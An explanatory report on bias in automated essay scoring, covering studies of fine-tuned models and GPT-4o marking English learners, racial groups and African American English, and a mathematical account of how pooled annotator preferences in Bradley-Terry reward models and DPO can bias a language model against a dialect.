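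CL-MEP reduced the gap by 39.9%, from 0.103 to 0.062, and raised QWK from 0.728 to 0.756. Giving second-language essays more weight in training reduced the gap by only 9%. Training the model to remove information about which group a writer belonged to reduced it by 31% but made the marks less accurate. The second-language essays whose scores CL-MEP corrected averaged 22 words per sentence, compared with 16 for second-language essays in general. Fan and Yun conclude that the original scorer had marked complex sentences down as if they were faulty.

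The original gap may be larger or smaller than these figures. ELLIPSE contains only essays by English learners, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing two collections, which may have had different questions and marking standards. Matching essays by mark also assumes that a 0.9 represents the same quality of writing in both collections.

CL-MEP also treats human marks as the measure of quality. If raters had taken half a mark off strong second-language essays, the method would match those essays with weaker native ones and teach the model that the two were equally good. It can reduce a penalty the model adds, but it would preserve the raters' own. BRIDGE could in principle offset some of a rater penalty, because it gives the top mark to answers in an English learner's style without asking a rater to mark them. A comparison with human marks might then make the corrected scorer look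 too generous to English learners.

### Adding essays written by a chatbot

In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, ETS researchers Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a more direct way to add training examples. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five PERSUADE essays, each set with the same mark and from pupils of one racial group. They asked the models to guess the writers' race and then write new essays of similar style and quality. Both models guessed poorly. GPT-4 favoured "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", largely regardless of the essays, and only about a third of the usable essays came with a correct guess.

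The researchers added the generated essays for every group except white pupils to 10,875 real ones, then fine-tuned a small version of DeBERTa. When the model was trained on the real essays alone, its marks averaged 0.15 standard deviations above the human ones. The most accurate of the augmented scorers, which used GPT-4o essays with wrong guesses about race, reduced this gap to 0.03. The researchers describe this as a reduction in bias.

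But the original scorer had overscored every group by a similar amount compared with human scorers, from 0.15 for white pupils to 0.18 for a small "Others" group, so most of the improvement came from correcting a general leniency. The spread between groups was 0.03 before the change and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards, depending on which generated essays the researchers used. Black and white pupils started level, but with the most accurate scorer Black pupils came out 0.05 lower. Essays with wrong guesses worked about as well as those with correct ones, so the benefit probably did not come from capturing how a particular group writes.

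The original scorer's equal treatment of Black and white pupils doesn't necessarily contradict the XLNet result, because the two studies measured different things. The ETS team averaged over whole groups without matching pupils on their human marks. An imperfect scorer tends to raise a low-scoring group's scores relative to its human marks in an unmatched comparison, while chance variation in the human marks lowers them in a matched one.

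Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, used a better measure: they standardised the human and machine marks before comparing groups, which removes any general leniency. They trained separate scorers for seven PERSUADE questions and found that generated essays appeared to reduce group gaps, especially for Asian and Pacific Islander pupils, but did not consistently make the marks more accurate. The test data contained only 15 to 43 essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils per question. With samples that small, chance would typically move a gap by roughly 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations, at least as much as the researchers' limit of 0.1.

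### Asking a chatbot for a mark

*Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same ETS researchers, studied chatbots that receive no marked examples. The Hechinger Report published figures from a draft of the work, in which GPT-4o marked 13,121 PERSUADE essays using the same scoring guide as the human raters. GPT-4o's average mark was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the raters. Its marks were about 0.9 points lower than the raters' for Black, Hispanic and white pupils, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils (3.2 compared with 4.3). E-rater, by contrast, gave test takers in mainland China higher marks than human raters did.

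GPT-4o also gave only three essays a 6, while the human raters gave 732 essays that score. Avoiding the ends of the scale, known as score compression, lowers the scores of the highest-scoring group the most. If a machine's marks rise by only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from human raters, a group that averages 0.6 points above everyone else will lose an extra 0.2 points, even if nothing else about its writing affects the marks. Asian American pupils had the highest average from human raters, about 0.6 points above the overall average, so compression could explain most of their extra loss.

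If compression were the whole explanation, Black and Hispanic pupils should have lost slightly less than white pupils, because their human marks in PERSUADE are lower on average. The published figures show about the same loss for all three groups. But the expected difference is only about 0.1 points, so rounding could hide it. Comparing pupils with equal human marks would be a better test.

Example essays seem to bring a model's average mark closer to the human average, but not to stop it from bunching marks in the middle of the scale. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each mark and told it what percentage of essays had received that mark. They then tested it on about 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0. Its averages were fairly close to the human ones, and the difference was not statistically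 significant for Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. However, it still gave too many 3s and 4s, and no 6s.

The study's main results are raw gaps in GPT-4o's marks. Black pupils averaged 0.71 standard deviations below Asian and Pacific Islander pupils, and the gap by English-learner status was 0.34. Human raters had also given Black pupils lower marks than Asian pupils, so the 0.71 gap is not evidence that GPT-4o widened the disparity. The researchers also compared human and machine averages and called the differences small or negligible for every group. But they counted only effects of at least 0.5 standard deviations as practically important, more than three times the usual 0.15 limit for a human-machine gap.

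Compression also makes group averages a poor guide to how a scorer treats strong writers. It can bring a low-scoring group's average closer to everyone else's while giving that group's best writers lower scores than human raters would.

### Writers with eleven first languages

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google language model that anyone can download, on 480 human-marked TOEFL essays about two questions. Gayed then used it to score 12,100 TOEFL essays about eight other questions, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages.

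The public version of these essays replaces the exact human mark with a low, medium or high band. Gayed therefore compared Gemma's marks for writers in the same band, a rough form of the conditional human-machine gap. German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average for their band and French speakers 0.32 above. Japanese and Korean speakers were both 0.34 below, and Chinese speakers 0.23 below. Spanish speakers did better than Chinese speakers relative to human marks, the reverse of the result in the 1999 test of e-rater.

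The differences affected which band a writer was placed in. Among essays that people had placed in the high band, Gemma moved down 48% of those by Japanese speakers and 14% of those by German speakers. The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, but Gemma's marks were below the band average for Korean speakers and above it for Spanish speakers.

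Real differences in quality within a band could explain some of the gap. The high band covers human marks from 4 to 5, and German speakers may have more 5s. If the human marks in each regional group follow a bell curve that fits the published band counts, writers with European first languages would average roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points more than East Asian writers within the medium and high bands. Gemma scored them about 0.3 points higher, so quality differences probably explain only part of the gap. ETS's exact marks would allow a better estimate.

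Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection. It scored German speakers 0.29 standard deviations higher than human raters did, the largest gap between model and human scores among the four language groups studied. Because two unrelated models both favoured German speakers, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of Gemma.

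### The gaps side by side

The table shows each scorer before any repair. All the figures are human-machine gaps except the one marked as raw.

| Study | Scorer | Group and comparison | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet, fine-tuned | Black pupils, compared with white | Lower | 0.07 SD at equal human marks |
| Badola and colleagues | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Black pupils, compared with white | Level | Under 0.01 SD |
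| Fan and Yun | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Strong second-language writers, compared with strong native speakers | Lower | 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuned | English learners, compared with other pupils | Fewer top marks | 1.2 percentage points |
| Wilkens and colleagues | CamemBERT, fine-tuned | French candidates, by language used most | No consistent gap | Small gaps not ruled out |
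| Johnson and Zhang | GPT-4o, no examples | Asian American pupils, compared with Black, Hispanic and white | Lower | About 0.2 points |
| Burleigh and colleagues | GPT-4o, with examples | Black pupils, compared with Asian and Pacific Islander | Lower | 0.71 SD (raw gap) |
| Gayed | Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 essays | East Asian first languages, compared with European | Lower | 0.21 to 0.33 points within a band |

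## Does dialect itself lower an essay's score?

Dialect probably does lower the scores that human raters give, although the best experiment leaves the size of the penalty very uncertain. Experiments on language models have found smaller effects or none, and a statistical study of more than 21,000 real essays found no penalty.

Differences in pass rates and average marks between racial groups can't show whether dialect itself lowers scores. *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment* (Johnson and VanBrackle, 2012) describes a dispute over the Regents' Writing Exam, a one-hour essay that Georgia's public universities introduced in 1971 and that students had to pass to continue their studies. In 1974, 37% of students at three predominantly Black colleges passed, compared with 71.4% across the university system. Critics charged that the exam punished students for their dialect. Charles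 Nash, an African American administrator who had helped create it, replied that it identified weaknesses so that colleges could correct them. Either a dialect penalty or unequal schooling could have produced the gap. Parallel texts, which are versions of the same text in different dialects, avoid this problem because the writer's schooling, ideas and effort are the same in both versions.

### What AAE looks like in an essay

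These features appear in the experiments:

| Feature | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | Sometimes they be $20 | Sometimes they are $20 |
| Negative concord | We didn't get no cards | We didn't get any cards |
| Absent copula (no form of *be*) | She so calm | She is so calm |
| Absent verbal *-s* | He walk to school every day | He walks to school every day |
| Absent possessive *-s* | My brother friends | My brother's friends |

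Some of these features mark a writer as an AAE speaker much more clearly than others. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues point out in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (2025) that negative concord is common in other American dialects, including those of many white Southerners. Habitual *be* is rarer and more distinctive, and people who don't speak AAE are often unaware that it has its own meaning. Other features look like typing mistakes. A writer who doesn't pronounce the last consonant of "industrialized" may write "industrialize areas", and a rater can't tell whether that reflects dialect or haste.

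### Nine essays in the marking queue

Johnson and VanBrackle ran their experiment inside the Georgia exam. Raters gave each essay a single overall mark of 1 (fail), 2 (pass) or 3 (high pass). The researchers took three essays from earlier years, one for each mark, and corrected the surface errors. They then made three versions of each essay, inserting eight errors into each version. One version had features of AAE, one had errors typical of second-language writers, and one had errors that speakers of standard English make, such as misspellings and comma splices. They chose eight because a pilot study suggested that eight were enough for readers to notice a pattern.

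The strong essay was about whether longer life is a blessing or a curse. Its AAE version included "My father company was able to help", its second-language version included "fill them of joy", and its standard-English version contained the misspelling "heathy". All three versions were in the same handwriting.

The exam's administrator added the nine essays to the normal marking queue. The raters, mostly part-time writing instructors with graduate training in English, did not know they were in a study. They had a reason to read carefully, because the system locked out anyone who misjudged too many of the control essays hidden in the queue. The researchers collected 430 ratings. After they merged repeat ratings of the same essay by the same person, 358 remained, or about 40 per essay. Only eight of those were 3s, so the analysis compared passes with fails.

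The table shows how many times higher the odds of failing were for the AAE version of each essay.

| Essay | Compared with second-language errors | Compared with standard-English errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.2 | About 2.1 |
| Middle | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Strong | 4.2 | 9.1 |

The 2.1 comes from dividing two of Johnson and VanBrackle's ratios, and it is too small to distinguish from chance with so few ratings. They report the other five as statistically significant.

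These are odds ratios, and the odds of failing are the number of failing ratings divided by the number of passing ones. An odds ratio of 9.1 therefore doesn't mean that an essay is 9.1 times as likely to fail, although Johnson and VanBrackle describe it that way. If 10% of raters failed the strong essay with standard-English errors, a ratio of 9.1 would mean that about 50% failed the AAE version, or five times as many. With 40 ratings of each version and failure rates like those, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 30, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure.

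Even so, the effect looks large next to the differences in quality between the essays. Compared with the strong essay with standard-English errors, the odds of failing were 7.5 times as high for the weak essay with the same kind of errors and 9.1 times as high for the strong essay with AAE features. So eight AAE features made an essay that had originally earned the top mark about as likely to fail as one that had originally failed.

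Johnson and VanBrackle also conclude that raters were lenient about second-language errors, but this is clear only when those errors are compared with AAE. Dividing their ratios again shows that, compared with standard-English errors, second-language errors roughly halved the weak essay's odds of failing and doubled the strong essay's. Neither difference would be distinguishable from chance.

### Dialect or the seriousness of the errors?

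Johnson and VanBrackle did not include a version without errors, so their experiment does not measure the rater penalty directly. It shows that essays with AAE features scored lower than essays with the same number of other errors. They acknowledge that the AAE errors could simply have been more serious, but argue that this is unlikely because each essay had eight errors and about 45 ratings. But extra ratings only reduce the role of chance, and do not correct for differences in seriousness, such as between a wrong verb form and a comma splice.

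The inserted errors give some reason to worry that raters were reacting partly to grammar in general. In the middle and strong essays, at least six of the eight standard-English errors were in spelling or punctuation, while nearly all the AAE features were grammatical. The standard-English version of the weak essay had more grammatical errors, two of which also appeared in the AAE version. The AAE disadvantage was smallest for that essay, about 2.1 compared with 6.1 and 9.1 for the other two. This is consistent with raters reacting partly to grammar, but three essays are too few to establish a pattern.

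In *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025) cite a 2018 study by Appelman and Schmierbach in which readers rated news articles with many grammatical errors as less credible and informative, whatever type the errors were.

The comparison with second-language errors is better evidence of a reaction to dialect, because those errors were also mostly grammatical, such as missing articles, wrong prepositions and scrambled word order. The AAE versions still had four to eight times the odds of failing. The match is imperfect, since many of the AAE features involved verb endings, and earlier research found that teachers treat verb-form errors as especially serious. But some second-language errors, such as "You should this time use wisely", depart from standard English at least as much as AAE features such as "hisself".

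Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that raters excuse learners because they are still learning, but see AAE features as carelessness by native speakers who could have written standard English. They cite a 1997 experiment by Rubin and Williams-James in which teachers received made-up information about writers' nationalities and were more lenient when they thought a writer was Asian. They also consider a more charitable motive, that raters were preparing students for employers who would be just as strict.

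The exam's rubric allowed a passing essay to contain "a few serious grammatical errors" if they did not obscure its meaning, but "several" could be a reason to fail. A rater could therefore use the rubric to justify failing an essay with eight AAE features. It would be much harder to use it to justify failing that essay while passing the same one with eight second-language errors. Johnson and VanBrackle do not regard their results as conclusive. Their study covers one exam and three essays, and they did not record the raters' backgrounds.

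### Repeating the experiment with GPT-4

Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano applied the same approach to GPT-4 in *Language Models and Dialect Differences* (2025), scoring essays with and without AAE features. According to a summary by Siedahmed and colleagues, who include Ocumpaugh, GPT-4's marks were slightly less biased than those of human raters, but its feedback was poor, partly because it misidentified parts of speech. Those raters, in an earlier experiment, had taken off more marks for AAE features than for bad writing.

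A follow-up study varied GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At low temperatures, GPT-4 consistently gave bad essays lower marks than good essays containing AAE. It gave better feedback at high temperatures but still singled out sentences with AAE features. In the same paper, Siedahmed and colleagues describe GPT-4 as reacting more strongly to AAE than to a bad essay. They may be referring to its feedback, since the marks at low temperatures don't fit that description.

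Both studies also tested prompts that described AAE features and asked GPT-4 to treat the essays as if the students had been told to write in their own voice. These prompts reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### Changing one feature in a maths answer

Siedahmed and colleagues then tested maths marks, which should not depend on English. They used 394 written answers to maths problems from ASSISTments, an online platform for American schools. Because the platform does not record pupils' race, they chose schools, mostly in the South, with many African American pupils. Each answer contained at least one of four features: habitual *be*, negative concord, "done" used for "did" (as in "I done it this way"), or nonstandard subject-verb agreement.

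For each answer, a researcher with training in AAE made a second version in which only the target feature was in standard English. GPT-4o then marked both from 0 to 4, using a rubric about mathematical understanding. It did this once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that listed the four features and told it not to mark pupils down for them. The average marks at a temperature of 0.5 were:

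| | Original answer | One feature standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Prompt naming AAE | 1.70 | 1.67 |

With the ordinary prompt, the original answers scored about 0.02 points lower than the altered versions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher. That rules out a large penalty for a single feature. The study could probably have ruled out a smaller one too by comparing each answer with its own altered version. The interval is about as wide as it would be if the two sets of answers came from different pupils. Paired comparisons should give a much narrower interval, because versions that differ by a word or two will usually get similar marks.

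The result is weak evidence about writing that contains a lot of AAE. Many of the altered answers still contained other dialect features and misspellings, so GPT-4o was often comparing nonstandard English with slightly less nonstandard English. If a scorer reacts to a pattern of features, as Johnson and VanBrackle thought their raters did, removing one feature may leave the pattern in place. The task probably matters too, since language models in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) rated AAE tweets as less intelligent than matched standard-English tweets.

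The prompt that named AAE had a much bigger effect. It raised the scores of the original answers by 0.34 points, or 8.5% of the available marks. But it also raised the scores of the standardised answers by 0.28 points, according to the averages in the table, so the 0.34-point rise alone is not good evidence that GPT-4o had been penalising dialect. The difference between the two increases, 0.06 points, is a better measure of how the instruction affected scoring of the dialect feature. This difference was 0.08 and 0.09 at the other two temperatures. Siedahmed and colleagues did not test whether it was statistically significant.

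Most of the rise could have come from a change in the rubric. The ordinary prompt required a "complete explanation or justification" for a 4, and the prompt that named AAE left out this requirement. The instruction may also have made GPT-4o more lenient about everything, including misspellings and incomplete sentences. An instruction to ignore dialect can therefore raise marks without making them fairer. To find out whether it has made them fairer, a developer would have to test it on standard-English answers as well, with the same rubric.

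### Why 21,420 essays showed no penalty

Siedahmed and colleagues also cite a 2022 thesis by Nesbitt, who looked for the penalty in 21,420 essays from Indiana's statewide test. Nesbitt used software to count AAE features and then fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that can estimate how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Dialect could explain why Black pupils received lower marks than white pupils only if Black pupils used more AAE features and essays with more of those features got lower marks.

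The second condition was not met. Marks rose very slightly as AAE use increased, with a coefficient of 0.05 that Nesbitt considered too small to matter. Black pupils still received lower marks. The data are the test's final marks, so they can't separate how raters treated AAE from how any scoring software did, but they count against the idea that AAE features explain much of the racial gap on that test.

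This is compatible with a severe penalty in Georgia if few pupils write essays like Johnson and VanBrackle's AAE examples. Pupils know that a test calls for formal English, and Nesbitt suggests that the test's instructions may have limited their use of AAE. Kim and colleagues counted nonstandard features by hand in 307 science essays by American eighth-graders and found none in 185 essays and four or more in only 44. These counts overstate the amount of AAE because they include second-language errors and missing apostrophes, as in "wont". An essay with eight AAE features would be unusual in a collection like this, so a heavy penalty on such essays would barely affect the overall relationship between AAE and marks.

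Software can also miscount dialect features. Siedahmed and colleagues searched for word sequences likely to contain habitual *be* and found 143 candidates. A trained researcher checked them and found that only 52 (36%) were habitual *be*. For example, "Should they be equal?" contains "they be" but is standard English. False matches like these make a dialect penalty look smaller than it is, in the same way as using race in place of dialect.

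Newer detectors also have problems. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (Porwal, Rozet and colleagues, 2025) compared how well rule-based programs, smaller language models and large ones found habitual *be* and multiple negation. The large models showed promise, but they were influenced by irrelevant features of the text and gave too much weight to whatever came last.

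Miscounting would shrink a penalty towards zero but wouldn't normally turn it into a small advantage. Essay length might, because longer essays tend to earn higher marks and also give a writer more opportunities to use a nonstandard form. More generally, pupils who use AAE features differ from other pupils in ways that a regression can only partly account for. Altering the essays avoids this problem.

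The ideal study would make controlled changes to thousands of real essays. *Content vs. Form* (2026) describes a way to do this, although it studies the score gap between richer and poorer pupils. A language model rewrites each essay several times, changing the vocabulary, sentence structure and grammatical polish while trying to preserve the ideas. The same method could produce AAE and standard-English versions, along with the error-free version that Johnson and VanBrackle lacked.

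Someone would need to check the rewrites closely, because even careful human editing can change the meaning. One pupil in the ASSISTments data wrote that "no one can't pay no more than" $12, which under negative concord means that $12 is the most anyone can pay. In the standardised version, anyone can pay more than $12. A scorer would be right to give the two versions different marks.

### Marking only the ideas

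If a test is meant to measure knowledge of science or maths, developers can try to build a scorer that ignores grammar. Kim and colleagues tested one such program, PyrEval, on the eighth-graders' science essays explaining the design of a roller coaster. PyrEval gives one point for each of six main ideas it finds, such as the law of conservation of energy.

The program looks for an idea by turning each of the pupil's sentences, or part of one, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with example sentences that express the idea, then measures how similar the two are. A similarity of 0.5 or more makes the pupil's sentence a possible match. The score doesn't include grammar, so nonstandard English can lower a pupil's score only if it changes the numbers that represent the sentence's meaning.

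Kim and colleagues checked PyrEval by hand on the 122 essays that contained at least one nonstandard feature. When a sentence contained both a main idea and a nonstandard feature, PyrEval identified the idea correctly 90% of the time. Its results matched the human coders' on every such sentence in 105 of the essays. In most of the other 17, it had credited the idea to a different sentence, which would not usually affect the pupil's mark. They concluded that none of the disagreements was a penalty for nonstandard English.

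That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence. Kim and colleagues don't give the success rate for sentences in standard English, and if it were 98%, a rate of 90% would suggest a penalty. A grammatical error may also have caused one of the misses. A pupil began a sentence with "The law conservation of energy", leaving out "of" after "law", and then stated the law correctly. PyrEval gave the sentence a similarity of 0.49, just too low for a match. Kim and colleagues attribute the miss to the threshold and note that PyrEval recognised the law in another pupil's sentence that had a different grammatical error. But a missing word could easily lower the similarity by 0.01. Rerunning PyrEval on the sentence with the "of" restored would show whether the pupil missed the point because of the error.

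## How could a majority of annotators bias a reward model against a dialect?

A majority of annotators can bias a reward model against a dialect just by preferring replies in standard English. Training fits a single score to everyone's choices, so the model will mostly reproduce the majority's preference, even if a minority consistently prefers the dialect. But the mix of annotators matters only if different groups of them disagree, and a reward model could also become biased against a dialect that its annotators don't dislike.

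### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every reply a positive strength. The chance that an annotator picks reply A over reply B is A's share of their combined strength, so a reply with a strength of 3 should beat a reply with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers commonly replace the strength with its logarithm, which can be any number. That logarithm is the reward, r:

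P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that A will win 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%.

During training, the developers adjust the reward model to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −ln P(chosen reply beats rejected reply)

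The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen reply a 90% chance of winning and 2.30 if it gave that reply a 10% chance, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default objective for training reward models on pairs of replies. Neither formula depends on who made the choice.

### Two groups, one score

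Suppose annotators compare two replies with the same content, one in standard English and one in AAE. Let p be the share of all their choices that go to the standard reply, and let d be its reward minus the AAE reply's reward. The model predicts that the standard reply will win a share σ(d) = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)], so the average loss is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln[1 − σ(d)]

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted share equals the actual one, which happens when

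d = ln[p / (1 − p)]

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the same condition for annotators with any mixture of preferences. The reward model learns only from the pooled rate.

Suppose that 90% of annotators choose the standard reply 70% of the time, and the other 10% choose it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The learned difference is ln(0.66 / 0.34), which is coincidentally also about 0.66. The table compares this with other pools of the same two groups.

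| Annotators | Standard reply chosen | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group only | 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% majority, 10% minority | 66% | 0.66 |
| 70% majority, 30% minority | 58% | 0.32 |
| Half and half | 50% | 0 |
| Minority group only | 30% | −0.85 |

With a 90/10 split, the minority reduces the majority's margin by about a fifth but does not change which reply scores higher. A reward model trained only on the minority's choices would have scored the AAE reply 0.85 higher than the other reply.

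If both groups choose the standard reply 70% of the time, the pooled rate is 70% and the learned reward difference is 0.85, whatever the mix of annotators. A skewed pool can therefore explain a biased reward model only if the groups also make different choices, and people who speak a dialect don't necessarily prefer it in a chatbot's replies.

### How a modest preference becomes a strong habit

Training a language model on these rewards can turn a modest preference into a near-total one. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard result to calculate the effect of a small shift in annotators' preferences. At the theoretical optimum, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds of producing the favoured reply by exp(d/λ), where λ is the strength of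 the penalty.

Suppose the language model was at first equally likely to write the standard reply or the AAE one. With d = 0.66 and λ = 1, it would end up writing the standard reply 66% of the time, which matches the annotators' choices. With λ = 0.1, it would write the standard reply about 99.9% of the time, even though a third of the votes went to the AAE reply.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated a case close to this example, with 60 artificial annotators who chose between replies signed with different names. On average the annotators favoured names coded as Black over names coded as white, but a third of them leaned the other way. When two replies differed only in the name, the one with the favoured kind of name won about two-thirds of the votes. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the choices without building a separate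 reward model. The probability that the model signed with a favoured name rose from about 52% to 99%. Names are much simpler than dialect, but the experiment shows that a large minority of annotators may have almost no effect on the final output.

### More than two replies

When there are more than two possible replies, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, a measure from voting theory, instead of by simple majority vote. A reply's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

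The proof uses the fact that when the loss is at its minimum, each reply's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, apart from a small technical correction. Otherwise, adjusting that reply's reward would reduce the loss further. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the replies that win more often on average must have the higher rewards.

One of their examples has three options, which could be three replies:

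| Reply | Value to annotators | Average value | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

In one example, most annotators prefer reply A to reply B, and A's average value is more than twice B's. The reward model still ranks B higher, because B beats a third reply, C, 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. Training on pooled comparisons can therefore favour a reply that nearly everyone finds acceptable over one that most people love.

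The main problem for a minority is that annotators' choices don't show how strongly they prefer one reply over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information lower scores, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms the few who need it. The same could happen with dialect. If 90% of annotators slightly prefer standard English and 10% find replies in AAE much more useful, the standard English reply still gets most of the votes.

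In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, the annotators' average bias towards the favoured names was equivalent to a reward difference of 1.13, but their pooled votes implied a difference of only 0.70. Some of the strength of preference was lost because even a very strong preference can't get more than 100% of one person's votes, so the weaker opposition cancelled more of it than it would have in a true average. This is not always bad, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

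The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of replies, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the learned rewards depend on which replies the developers sampled. Choices pooled from groups that disagree usually don't fit it perfectly. The reward for an AAE reply could therefore change if the developers sampled different replies, even if no annotator changed their mind.

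The third assumption matters because a reward model scores an internal representation of the reply. Dong and colleagues note that two replies with the same representation must get the same reward. A model that could not distinguish AAE from standard English therefore could not learn to prefer one, no matter how many annotators did. Modern language models almost certainly can distinguish them.

Pooling can also preserve a minority's preference if the prompt reveals whose judgement applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this by accident in a data set where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two sets of prompts differed enough for reward models to learn which standard applied to each. To study pooling without this cue, the researchers had to relabel half of the data using the opposite standard. A reward model trained on the mixture then scored the unsafe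 reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness.

If speakers of African American English (AAE) judged most of the replies to prompts written in AAE, a reward model could learn to favour AAE for those prompts and standard English for others. If developers assigned annotators to prompts at random, a prompt's dialect would not help the model predict who had judged the replies.

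### Why scores for different prompts are hard to compare

Bradley-Terry training does not determine the size or even the direction of the difference in average score between replies to prompts written in AAE and replies to the same prompts in standard English. If the replies to the AAE prompts score one point lower on average, that gap alone does not establish dialect bias.

To see why, take any reward r(x, y) for reply y to prompt x, and add any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The difference between two replies to the same prompt becomes

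[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Annotators choose between replies to the same prompt, so the added term cancels and the loss is the same for both versions of the reward. The researcher could add five points to every reply to an AAE prompt, reversing the gap, and the model would fit the annotators' choices just as well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, shows that both versions also lead to the same optimal language model.

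In practice, a prompt's average reward does seem to contain some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to pick the best 30% of replies from a collection covering many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average reward, estimated from a separate set of replies. Human ratings of the selected replies fell for all six main models, and by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for the three trained on pairwise preferences. Presumably, what a reward model learns from one prompt carries over to others, even though the loss does not require this.

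A low average score for replies to AAE prompts could do harm even if it has no effect on reinforcement learning. Developers sometimes use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring replies across all prompts. If replies to AAE prompts score a point lower on average, fewer of them will be kept, and the next language model will learn from fewer conversations with AAE speakers.

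Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. This makes scores from several reward models easier to combine, but it also pulls the average rewards for different prompts together, even when one prompt has excellent replies and another has poor ones. Annotators could instead compare replies to different prompts, which would put those prompts on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this. To test for dialect bias, it is simpler to keep the prompt fixed and score parallel replies to it.

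### Three routes to a biased reward model

Annotators who dislike the dialect are the most obvious source of bias. A reward model trained on their choices should consistently score replies in the dialect lower than equivalent replies in the standard variety, whichever pretrained language model it started from. It should also predict these annotators' choices about dialect well. Collecting more choices from the same people would make the penalty more precise but wouldn't reduce it, while using annotators with different preferences would change it.

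Preference data alone cannot prove that a majority of annotators has biased a reward model against a dialect. Ferrara and colleagues list language variety among the things that may sway annotators. They prove that researchers can use annotators' choices to measure how their biases differ, but not how much bias they all share. If every annotator favours replies in the standard dialect by an extra 0.5, the data look the same as if those replies were really better by 0.5. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need evidence other than the votes, or must decide what should count as quality.

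A second possibility is that annotators are fair but hardly any of the replies they compare contain the dialect. The training data then have few examples of how to score it, and the model makes more mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest what these mistakes might look like. For each task and model size, they took five pretrained models that differed only in their random starting point and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when reward models built on different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 new replies, they disagreed more than half the time on two tasks.

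If rarity is the cause, a reward model should predict choices about dialect less accurately than other choices, and separately trained models should disagree about dialect replies. The errors may go in both directions or mostly in one. For example, a model that has learned to treat missing words as a sign of carelessness might also treat "she working" as careless. Scarce examples had a one-sided effect on the science-answer scorer described earlier, which gave English learners even fewer top marks than the raters did.

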